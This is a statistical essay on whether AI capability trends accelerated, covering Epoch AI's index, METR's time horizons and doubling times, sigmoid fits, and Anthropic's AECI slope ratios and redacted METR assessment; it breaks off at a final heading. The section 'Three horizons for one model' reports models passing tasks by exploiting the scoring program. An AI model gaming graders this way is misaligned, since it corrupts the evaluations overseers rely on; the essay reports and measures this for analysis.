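On the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index, the data strongly favoured acceleration over a single straight line from 2023 onwards. The reasoning split did best overall, showing a one-off jump for reasoning models and then a pace two to three times that of other models. But several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure. This supports a speed-up but doesn't show whether it was a single event or the start of a continuing acceleration. Curves that fit about equally well today give very different forecasts for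 2028.

The split between reasoning models and other models also relies partly on hindsight. In June 2024, no forecaster knew that OpenAI was about to release a new type of model, or that the distinction would matter. The forecasts also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because successive windows overlap. Fewer than four non-overlapping six-month periods fit between June 2024 and April 2026.

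WeirdML V2 was the exception, as a single straight line fitted its data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. It adds that the WeirdML series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break could easily go unnoticed.

### Splitting by date and splitting by type

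In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted the two lines again, using newer data and only the ECI. The frontier of reasoning models advanced by 14 points a year, based on 13 record-setting models from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The frontier of other models advanced by 6 points a year, based on 10 record-setting models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

Splitting models by type differs from moving the April 2024 break to another date. Non-reasoning models stay on the old line even if they were released later, whereas a split by date would put them on the new one. The two lines also don't have to meet. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at 132.6. This 4.7-point jump equals about nine months of progress at the old pace.

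The jump also helps to explain why the bent line breaks so early. If extended backwards, Epoch AI's two lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. A continuous curve can't include the jump, so it has to turn upwards earlier. The break on 8 April therefore need not correspond to any event.

The two types overlapped from September 2024 to February 2025. Five of the ten record-setters on the slower line came out in those months, but none appear in the frontier series because o1-mini and then o1 held the overall record. A line through the five earlier models rises by 2.3 points a year, compared with 6 points a year when all ten are included.

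Progress in non-reasoning models also seems to have sped up. Their best score rose by 3.8 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about 3 points a year, and by 7.6 points in the next eight months to GPT-4.5, or about 11 points a year. We can't establish this firmly from ten models with intervals several points wide, but it counts against the idea that training models to reason was the whole cause. A general change in the spring or summer of 2024 fits the data about as well as that explanation.

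Epoch AI is careful about the cause of the apparent speedup because developers made three changes within a few months. They began to use more computing power on each answer, used more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and had models write out their reasoning. The label "reasoning model" covers all three changes, and the scores can't show how much each contributed.

The labels are approximate too. Epoch AI treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, including non-reasoning models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 of April 2025, which scored 137.5, about the same as GPT-4.5. This doesn't affect the faster line, because those models set no records on it, but it ends the slower line in February 2025. The analysis therefore can't show whether non-reasoning models would have kept improving at 6 points a year.

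Epoch AI also used the faster line to calculate a 90% prediction range for the next record-setting model's score. It refitted the line to 500 alternative versions of the index, to allow for errors in the scores, and added the usual scatter of models around the line. For early September 2026, the line gives 165.3, with a range of 162 to 171. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 in Lee's comparison is close to the middle of that range, which is some evidence that the faster pace has lasted.

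### Whether the scale changed instead

The ECI and METR's time horizons both show a faster pace after 2024. Epoch AI fitted a line with a bend to the time horizons and found a 40% acceleration beginning in October 2024. The two measures may share an error, because the tests behind both changed along with the models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were unrelated.

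An index that links old and new benchmarks can speed up just because the tests changed, even if every skill improves at a constant rate. For example, knowledge recall might improve by 8 points a year and multi-step reasoning by 16. If the old benchmarks test only recall and the new ones only reasoning, the index will rise at 8 points a year and then at 16. METR's tasks could produce a similar effect, since differences among weak models show up mainly on very short tasks, and differences among strong models mainly on long ones that require many correct steps in a row.

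The timing fits this explanation closely. Of the 39 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list, 17 appeared by the end of 2023. The other 22 appeared after the fitted break of 8 April 2024, beginning with the computer-use test OSWorld three days later. Many of these 22 involve programming, mathematics or long tasks, where reasoning models do well.

Some of Epoch AI's results help show whether changes in the tests caused the apparent acceleration, though none was designed to check this. The mathematics index covers only one subject, so a shift from language questions to mathematics can't explain its acceleration. A shift from easier to harder mathematics still could, because among the benchmarks that Epoch AI names as its main sources, only MATH Level 5 dates from before 2024. WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark and shows no acceleration, which would make sense if changes in the tests caused the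 acceleration elsewhere. But its unusual conditions could also explain this result, as Epoch AI suggests.

Ho and colleagues also checked whether developers had tuned their models to well-known benchmarks. They estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks on which leading developers publish results and from benchmarks on which those developers don't, using only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups were similarly hard. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the publicised group, equal to two or three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a gap of that size, with an average p-value of 0.22. Heavy tuning is therefore a less likely explanation, but the test can't show whether the scale changed in 2024 because it leaves out every benchmark from before that year.

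In another check, Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times and refitted the model. The average pace stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the trials. That range is for the pace over the whole period, not for the ratio between the paces in its two parts. They also replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which predicted scores about equally well. The scores therefore provide little evidence about the exact shape of the curve, and the distances between models depend on that shape.

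A more direct test would estimate the break using only benchmarks that already existed in early 2024 and still separated the best models for some time afterward. GPQA Diamond and the first ARC-AGI are candidates. If the break disappeared, the new tests would be the likely cause, and if it remained, the objection would be much weaker. Few benchmarks qualify, because most of the older ones had saturated by then.

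### Mathematics, programming and everything else

Even if the acceleration was real, it may have been narrow. Epoch AI points out that the three measures on which it found acceleration concentrate on mathematics and programming. Developers have worked hard on both fields, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers automatically. Epoch AI concludes that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

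Other work by Epoch AI suggests a broader effect. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one general dimension dominates scores on 39 benchmarks. Models that improve in mathematics tend to improve in other subjects too, and a model's ECI predicts its individual scores well. If the ECI started rising faster in 2024, scores in many subjects should have done the same.

This argument is incomplete, because scores in different subjects can correlate strongly over several years even if their rates of improvement differ within that period. If mathematics scores had started rising twice as fast in 2024 while writing scores rose at the same rate as before, newer models would still be better at both, and one dimension would still account for most of the differences between old and new models. Detecting the difference would require a separate trend for each subject, based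 on benchmarks that cover many years of models. Epoch AI names the shortage of such benchmarks as the main limit on its analysis and says it would like to add some from outside mathematics and programming.

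## METR's time horizons and the choice of window

METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The series begins with OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and covers more years than most measures of AI capability. Its growth is roughly exponential, so analysts usually fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and report a doubling time. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026 and named the new version Time Horizon 1.1, it gave three doubling times that differ only in how far back the data go (METR, 2026).

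| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year | Projected horizon, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 22 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 45 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 124 hours |

The last two columns are calculations from the Time Horizon 1.1 figures. A horizon that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year. The projections start from the 320 minutes that METR measured for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Thirteen months later, the forecasts from the longest and shortest windows differ by a factor of more than five.

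### The start date as a smoothing setting

A line fitted to a window uses every model inside it and ignores every model before it. A long window averages out more noise but takes longer to register a change of pace, which is the same trade-off that λ controls in the HP filter. For n evenly spaced models over L years, each with an independent error of standard deviation σ, the standard error of the slope is approximately

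σ × √(12 / n) / L

If models arrive at a steady rate, halving the window also halves the number of models, and the standard error becomes 2.8 times as large. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. METR gives none for the period since 2024, but scaling the first interval for the shorter span and smaller number of models suggests a range of roughly 70 to 120 days, which overlaps with the first.

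The start date matters so much because the horizon hardly moved in 2023. METR gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 3.6 minutes for the November version. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes in February 2025. A window that starts in 2024 leaves out the flat year and keeps all of the steep rise.

The trend is slower if the window starts in 2025. METR's table lists four models from that year that set records: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 60 minutes, OpenAI's o3 with 121, GPT-5 with 214 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 320. A least-squares line through the logarithms of these values gives a doubling time of 120 days. The 89-day figure therefore depends a good deal on the months when reasoning models first appeared, much like the late-2024 jump in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

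The blog post *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of three months for models from 2025 alone and four months for models from 2024 and 2025. These match METR's figures for the periods since 2024 and since 2023, respectively, so the post's windows are probably a year off. Its headline of tenfold growth per year comes from a doubling time of 3.5 months. An author of METR's original paper writes in a note on the method's limitations (METR (2026)) that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, which is a similar pace. He also thinks many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

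By November 2026, the doubling time usually given was four months, or eightfold growth per year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives this as the pace of METR's original plot. The figure lies between METR's January results for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

Estimating the date of the bend, as Epoch AI did, avoids choosing a start date by hand. An informal resampling test shows how much that estimate depends on individual models. The analyst dropped a random 20% of METR's record-setting models, compared a straight line with a bent one by BIC, and repeated this a few thousand times. The data clearly favoured the bent line. The median date of the bend was late April 2024, and half of the dates fell between late February and early May 2024. The 5th percentile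 was much earlier, at the start of 2023, but the 95th was only a few weeks after the median, in mid-May 2024.

This test probably makes the bend look more certain than it is, because any two samples share most of their models and the procedure treats every horizon as exact. If all the recent horizons are too high, they are too high in every sample. Epoch AI dated the bend in the same series to October 2024, which is outside the range that resampling gave.

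### Why the measurement error changes over time

The next table gives METR's 95% intervals for six models. The last column converts the width of each interval into months of progress at a doubling time of four months.

| Model | Horizon | Interval | Upper end ÷ lower end | Width in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | 4.3 | 8 |
| o3 | 121 min | 74–201 min | 2.7 | 6 |
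| GPT-5 | 214 min | 117–480 min | 4.1 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 min | 170–729 min | 4.3 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 5.3–66 h | 12.5 | 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 8.5–55 h | 6.5 | 11 |

Measured in minutes, the error becomes much larger along the series. On a logarithmic scale, it is fairly steady up to late 2025, with the narrowest interval for o3, and then grows. The interval for Opus 4.6 covers well over a year of progress, although Anthropic released the model less than three months after Opus 4.5.

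The main reason is a shortage of long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, only 31 take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. Calibrating a long task takes a skilled person a day or longer, and that person may still fail. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 and relies on estimates for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the small number of long tasks and their guessed times as reasons not to take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally.

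The old suite also had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that the best models passed through in 2025, as the post *How to game the METR plot* points out. Running a model more times on the same tasks helps only a little. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new measurements, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours and always failed another third, so for these two thirds a single run gives as much information as six.

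A test also needs tasks that the model fails. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR locates a model's ability between the tasks it can do and the tasks it can't, and that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. The results then cover mostly the upper part of the success curve, so the estimate of where it falls to 50% depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape.

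METR (2026) tested this dependence by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, and it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled in the same experiment.

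Shallow curves therefore tend to overstate 50% horizons and understate 80% horizons for the strongest models. This may explain why the recent acceleration looks weaker at 80% success. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* places Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend for 50% success and on or slightly below the trend for 80%.

A few tasks can also determine one model's result. When METR left out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, most 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

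Todd's claim that a single data point has little effect on the best-guess trend holds for the series since 2019, but not for a short window. Adding Opus 4.6 with a time horizon of 12 hours to the four record-setting models of 2025 shortens their doubling time from 120 days to 109, while adding it at 7 hours 11 minutes lengthens the doubling time to 131 days. Each point's influence on the slope is proportional to its distance from the middle of the window, so the latest model has more influence than most, and here its time horizon is also the least certain. Weighting points by their precision would reduce its influence.

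Still, a test can tell two models apart even when their intervals overlap. The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that the intervals of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet is obviously better. METR's intervals mostly reflect uncertainty from which tasks happen to be in the suite, and some of that uncertainty cancels when models are compared on the same tasks. The post also argues more broadly that the trend is visible over years but not over months, which seems right for the most recent models.

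### Three horizons for one model

Some uncertainty comes from how testers mark an answer. Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR searches for such cases with keywords and language models, and human reviewers then decide how to score them. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that decision determined the result. In June 2026 METR (2026) published three values:

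| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, equivalent to a year and a half of progress at a doubling time of four months. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval for that estimate reaches 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust.

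The first value implies no growth from the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 about twenty weeks earlier. The second implies a doubling every eight weeks, and the third a doubling every month. More runs would not narrow this range, because it comes from a scoring rule. To judge the model's ability, METR also used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is sensible for assessing a model, but the resulting judgement can't count as evidence for the trend because it is partly based on it.

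### Changes to the test and the model

METR has changed its measurement setup several times. For Time Horizon 1.1 it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks, updated 53 and added 73. It also moved its evaluations from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute.

The new suite steepened the trend by lowering the horizons of early models and raising those of recent ones. The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This is a 21% shorter doubling time and a 26% higher rate of progress, though METR describes it as 20% faster progress.

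The software change explains little of this. METR ran three models on the new suite with both the old and the new software and got nearly the same results, such as 116 and 119 minutes for o3. It thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

The new doubling time lies within the old one's confidence interval, but this offers limited reassurance because the two suites share most of their tasks, and METR acknowledges that the interval describes what could happen with an entirely new set. The doubling time since 2019 is unchanged at 196 days, but this is also weak evidence that the method is stable, because METR reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

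On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The fitting procedure had penalized steep success curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. For an AI model that solves most of the tasks, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon is too long. For one that fails most of them, the estimated horizon is too short. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had smaller effects on earlier ones.

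The doubling times in METR's January table predate this correction, so the mistake makes them too short, though probably only slightly. A doubling time of 89 days implies 6.3 doublings between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5. Cutting the time horizon at the end of that period by 20% removes 0.3 doublings and lengthens the doubling time to about 93 days.

METR's update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), changed the task suite again. According to Newsroom America, it added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. For instance, when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Longer tasks should narrow the intervals for strong models.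 More open-ended tasks may also change what the horizon measures, and a trend fitted across the old and new suites would include both effects.

### Errors that recent models share

Smoothing works by averaging, and averaging only removes errors that differ from model to model. Suppose each of n recent measurements has an error of its own with variance σ_i², and all of them have a common error with variance σ_c². The variance of their average error is then

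σ_c² + σ_i² / n

Adding models shrinks the second term but not the first. The HP filter, a moving average and a fitted line all have this limit because they use only the measured values, so they cannot distinguish an error shared by the recent values from progress.

METR's series is especially exposed to such errors because horizons grow over time, so any error that varies with task length also varies with date. The measured task lengths are an obvious source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of its staff's estimates within a factor of 4. Because these measurements are noisy, the lengths of the tasks that look longest are likely to be overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the models that can solve them.

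To estimate how noise in the task lengths affects the horizons, METR added more noise and extrapolated back to a case without any. This suggested that the true horizon of Opus 4.6 could be 25–40% lower under the current statistical model, while the horizons of most models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed. METR warns against relying on the exact numbers, because the effect of adding noise ranged from no change in some trials to more than doubling the horizon in others.

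The damage to the trend depends on the window. If measurements in the last part of a window, a fraction f of its length, are all too high by s doublings, the slope of a line through evenly spaced models is too high by

6 × s × f × (1 − f) / L

An overestimate of 30% relative to the measured value is about half a doubling. If it affects the last six months of a two-year window, the slope is too high by 0.28 doublings a year, and a true doubling time of 122 days appears as 111 days. In a seven-year window with a true doubling time of 196 days, the same error shortens the estimate by only about three days. A longer window therefore reduces the effect of the error, but only by giving recent data less weight, which also makes any real change of pace in those data harder to see.

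An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, because it shifts the logarithms of all the horizons by the same amount and leaves the slope as it was. This helps explain the results of *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that includes the uncertainty in human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

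ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If so, long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, because stronger people finish sooner. If true times are proportional to the measured times raised to a power g, the logarithm of every horizon is multiplied by g, so the doubling time is divided by g. With g = 1.1, a measured doubling time of 122 days would become 111 days. METR has data on individual workers that could settle this, and ErnestScribbler has asked for it.

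Task difficulty for AI may also rise unevenly with the logarithm of human time, rather than in a straight line as METR's model assumes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the line with a flexible curve and fitted it to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted held-out results better than METR's approach.

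The best models crossed most of the flat stretch in the nine months between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a modest gain in ability could have produced much of the steep rise that looks like acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but their curve gives a reason to doubt that ability improved fastest when time horizons rose fastest. Starting the window in early 2025 avoids most of this problem, though it leaves few models.

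### An exponential or a sigmoid

The choice between a straight and a bent line leaves open whether growth will eventually level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025:

h = γ × σ(δ_1 × d + δ_2)

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling and σ is the logistic function. The fitted inflection point, where growth starts to slow, is 6 June 2025. The mean squared error was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. These must be in squared minutes, since the longest horizon in the data was about three hours. Ge and colleagues conclude that a plateau is plausible, but accept that continued exponential growth is also plausible.

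The comparison favours the sigmoid in two ways, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge both. First, they measured the error on the same models they had used for the fit, which helps the sigmoid because it has more parameters. Second, they measured the error in minutes, although METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms. When the errors are squared in minutes, a 20% error on a horizon of 170 minutes counts about 1,800 times as much as a 20% error on one of 4 minutes, so the sigmoid needs to fit only the latest models well.

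A rough reconstruction shows that the early models have little effect on the fit. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's old suite gave 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July, so the ceiling must be between three and four hours. A curve with that ceiling and inflection date that also passes close to the other 2025 models gives GPT-4 a horizon of well under a minute. METR's old value was 5.4 minutes, so the curve is off by more than three doublings, yet this error adds less than 30 squared minutes to the sum of squared errors over 15 models. Up to late 2025, the ratio between the upper and lower ends of METR's intervals is roughly constant, which suggests that a logarithmic scale is better for judging the fit.

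Later measurements soon exceeded the ceiling. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the dataset, and METR estimated its time horizon at 289 minutes on the old suite. METR published this estimate in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper. That result alone was not decisive, because the lower end of its interval was 110 minutes. But the intervals for Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview start at 5.3 and 8.5 hours, both well above the ceiling. Opus 4.6 also stays above the ceiling under METR's alternative models and noise corrections, which give a lowest estimate of just over five hours.

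Ge and colleagues also propose a model with two sigmoids, one for the base model's abilities and one for reasoning. It multiplies the two contributions, so a new technology can sustain overall growth after an older one levels off. The inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. With a mean squared error of 204, this model fits the data less closely than the single sigmoid, but it makes a more interesting forecast, staying near METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelling off.

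The measurements up to mid-2026 were too high for both curves. At a doubling time of seven months, METR's old trend would have reached six or seven hours by July 2026, but Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours in February. The plateau is harder to test. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with Time Horizon 1.1, and because no task is longer than 30 hours, a plateau at 40 hours would look much like continued doubling. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update shows exponential growth, which is evidence against a plateau in July, although the two forecasts diverge only gradually.

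METR rejects a logistic trend for a different reason, calling it a poor fit because METR has seen no sign of growth slowing. This goes too far, because a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling fits exponential data as well as an exponential does. METR's stronger argument is that, with data only from the early part of the curve, small changes in the measurements can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

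If x = δ_1 × d + δ_2, the sigmoid is γe^x / (1 + e^x), and the exponential that matches it at early dates is γe^x. The sigmoid is therefore lower by a factor of 1 + e^x. When it has reached 10% of its ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential, or 0.15 doublings. At the inflection point it is 50% below, or one doubling. METR's interval for o3, the narrowest in the table above, implies a standard error of nearly 0.4 doublings. With that precision, a measurement of a single model could not detect the gap with much confidence until the sigmoid had passed 40% of its ceiling.

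Several models together could reveal it somewhat earlier if their errors were independent. But an exponential is the limit of a sigmoid as its ceiling grows without bound, so the best sigmoid can never fit worse than the best exponential on the same data and measure of error. Refitting the sigmoid with the 2026 models included would simply raise its ceiling and move its inflection point later.

Forecasts made in advance are a better test, provided they are scored on a log scale and against tasks long enough for the models to fail. The single sigmoid failed such a test within months, which rules out a time horizon ceiling of three or four hours. But a curve with a ceiling of several hundred hours would so far have produced almost the same measurements as an exponential.

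## Anthropic's rate of progress since October 2025

METR's time horizons stopped giving reliable values for the strongest models in 2026, so the question of whether progress has sped up again now depends more on indices that combine many benchmarks. Anthropic has an index of its own, the AECI, which it builds like the Epoch Capabilities Index but with internal benchmarks and unreleased models added. To measure a change of pace, Anthropic fits one line to its best scores before a chosen date and another to its best scores after that date, and divides the second slope by the first:

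slope ratio = b₂ / b₁

A ratio of 2 means the index is rising twice as fast as before. Points on the AECI and on Epoch AI's public index are not interchangeable, but a ratio has no units, so the two indices should give the same ratio for the same models if one scale is just a shifted and stretched version of the other.

### Two slopes, two errors

Both slopes contain errors, and both errors enter the ratio. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the slopes and the errors are independent, the standard error of the ratio, as a fraction of the ratio itself, is approximately

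√((s₁ / b₁)² + (s₂ / b₂)²)

Suppose a company has eight record-setting models in the 19 months before the break and six in the 12 months after it, and each score has noise of 2 points. The formula for the error of a slope in METR's windows, σ√(12/n)/L, gives standard errors of 1.5 points a year before the break and 2.8 after it. If the slopes are 15 and 28.5 points a year, their ratio is 1.9 with an error of about 14%, so a 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 2.5. With only three models in the six months after the break, the interval would run from 1.1 to 3.4, or from almost no change to more than a tripling.

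Underestimating the baseline changes the ratio more than overestimating it by the same amount. If the recent pace is 28.5 and the true baseline is 15, estimating the baseline 3 points too low raises the ratio from 1.9 to 2.4, while estimating it 3 points too high lowers the ratio to 1.6. The error can also be larger than the formula gives if the two lines must meet at the break, as they did in Epoch AI's analysis of 2024. A score that is too high at the break makes the first line too steep and the second too flat, and both changes lower the ratio.

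### One outlier in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and Claude Opus 4.7 nine days later. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic compared both models with a line through the eight models that had advanced its frontier up to Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The line rose about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, and Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 above it.

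Luck alone is unlikely to explain the 5.8 points. If the noise is 2 points and the eight models are evenly spread over two years, the line's forecast for April 2026 has a standard error of about 2.5 points, including the noise in the new score. Mythos Preview therefore scored about 2.3 standard errors above the forecast.

Even if the whole excess is real, a single model can't show what kind of change produced it. The distance above the old line at date t is

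J + c × (t − T)

where J is a one-off jump, c is the change in slope and T is the date when the new slope began. One measured distance leaves three unknowns. The next table gives four explanations that all fit Mythos Preview exactly.

| Explanation of the 5.8 points | Pace afterwards, points a year | Slope ratio | Distance above the old line by April 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | 13.6 | 1.0 | 6 |
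| New slope since the start of October 2025 | 24.9 | 1.8 | 17 |
| New slope since Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 29.4 | 2.2 | 22 |
| New slope since Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 48.3 | 3.6 | 41 |

Anthropic's own estimates were just as sensitive to the date of the break. With a break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With a break ten weeks later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. Anthropic said it did not know whether the new slope would continue.

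Opus 4.7 was not well above the old line, as it should have been if all of Anthropic's models had been improving at the new pace. This is some evidence against a general acceleration by that date. Mythos is a new and larger class of model than Opus, and a move to a larger class could raise the frontier once without changing the pace within either class. Opus 4.7 is the observation that best supports such a one-off jump, but it had no effect on the ratio because the fit included only models that advanced the frontier, and Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview.

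### From the system cards to METR's assessment

Later estimates were lower than 4.28. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. On 5 November METR reported 1.9, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic had not released. These differences are too small to show that the acceleration itself grew during the autumn, since the standard error of a ratio of 1.9 was almost 0.3 in the example above.

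METR based its estimate on an unusually close study of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

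METR placed the break in October 2025 and compared the year after it with the period from March 2024. It estimated a slope ratio of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By November, about a year of data followed the October 2025 break, whereas Anthropic's April estimates had at most four and a half months. The exact date of the break should therefore matter much less than it did in April, but other choices in the analysis still matter. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and the lower end is outside the 95% interval. That interval covers only the error within one method, so someone who doubts the method should expect a wider one.

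METR's overall judgement also covers a wider range. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that this judgement also draws on evidence other than the AECI, and that METR's staff did not all agree on it.

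The unreleased models are the main thing METR could add to the public record. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three recent ones. Model 2 finished training in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR's data also include an unreleased model from 2022.

The three recent models come last in the series, so they strongly influence the slope. With six evenly spaced models over a year, an error of 2 points in the last score changes the slope by 1.4 points a year and the ratio by about 0.1. Unreleased models also need dates comparable with those of older ones. If an analyst dates old models by their release and new ones by the end of their training, the new scores are placed too early and the pace looks too fast. Spreading a gain of 28.5 points over fourteen months instead of twelve would lower a ratio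 of 1.9 to 1.6. METR's chart gives Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 the same dates as public models, which seems to avoid the problem for those two but not for Model 4.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

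The full report ran to about 100 pages. According to thezvi, the redactions cover the detailed description of METR's data and the analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. Chan and Huamani say that the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster.

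The AECI chart is still available, so outsiders can redraw the trend lines, but they can't rebuild the index from its internal benchmarks. For the public index, they can list which benchmarks appeared before and after the 2024 break to see whether a change in the tests might have caused it. They can't make the same check for October 2025 on the AECI.

### A jump, a new slope or both

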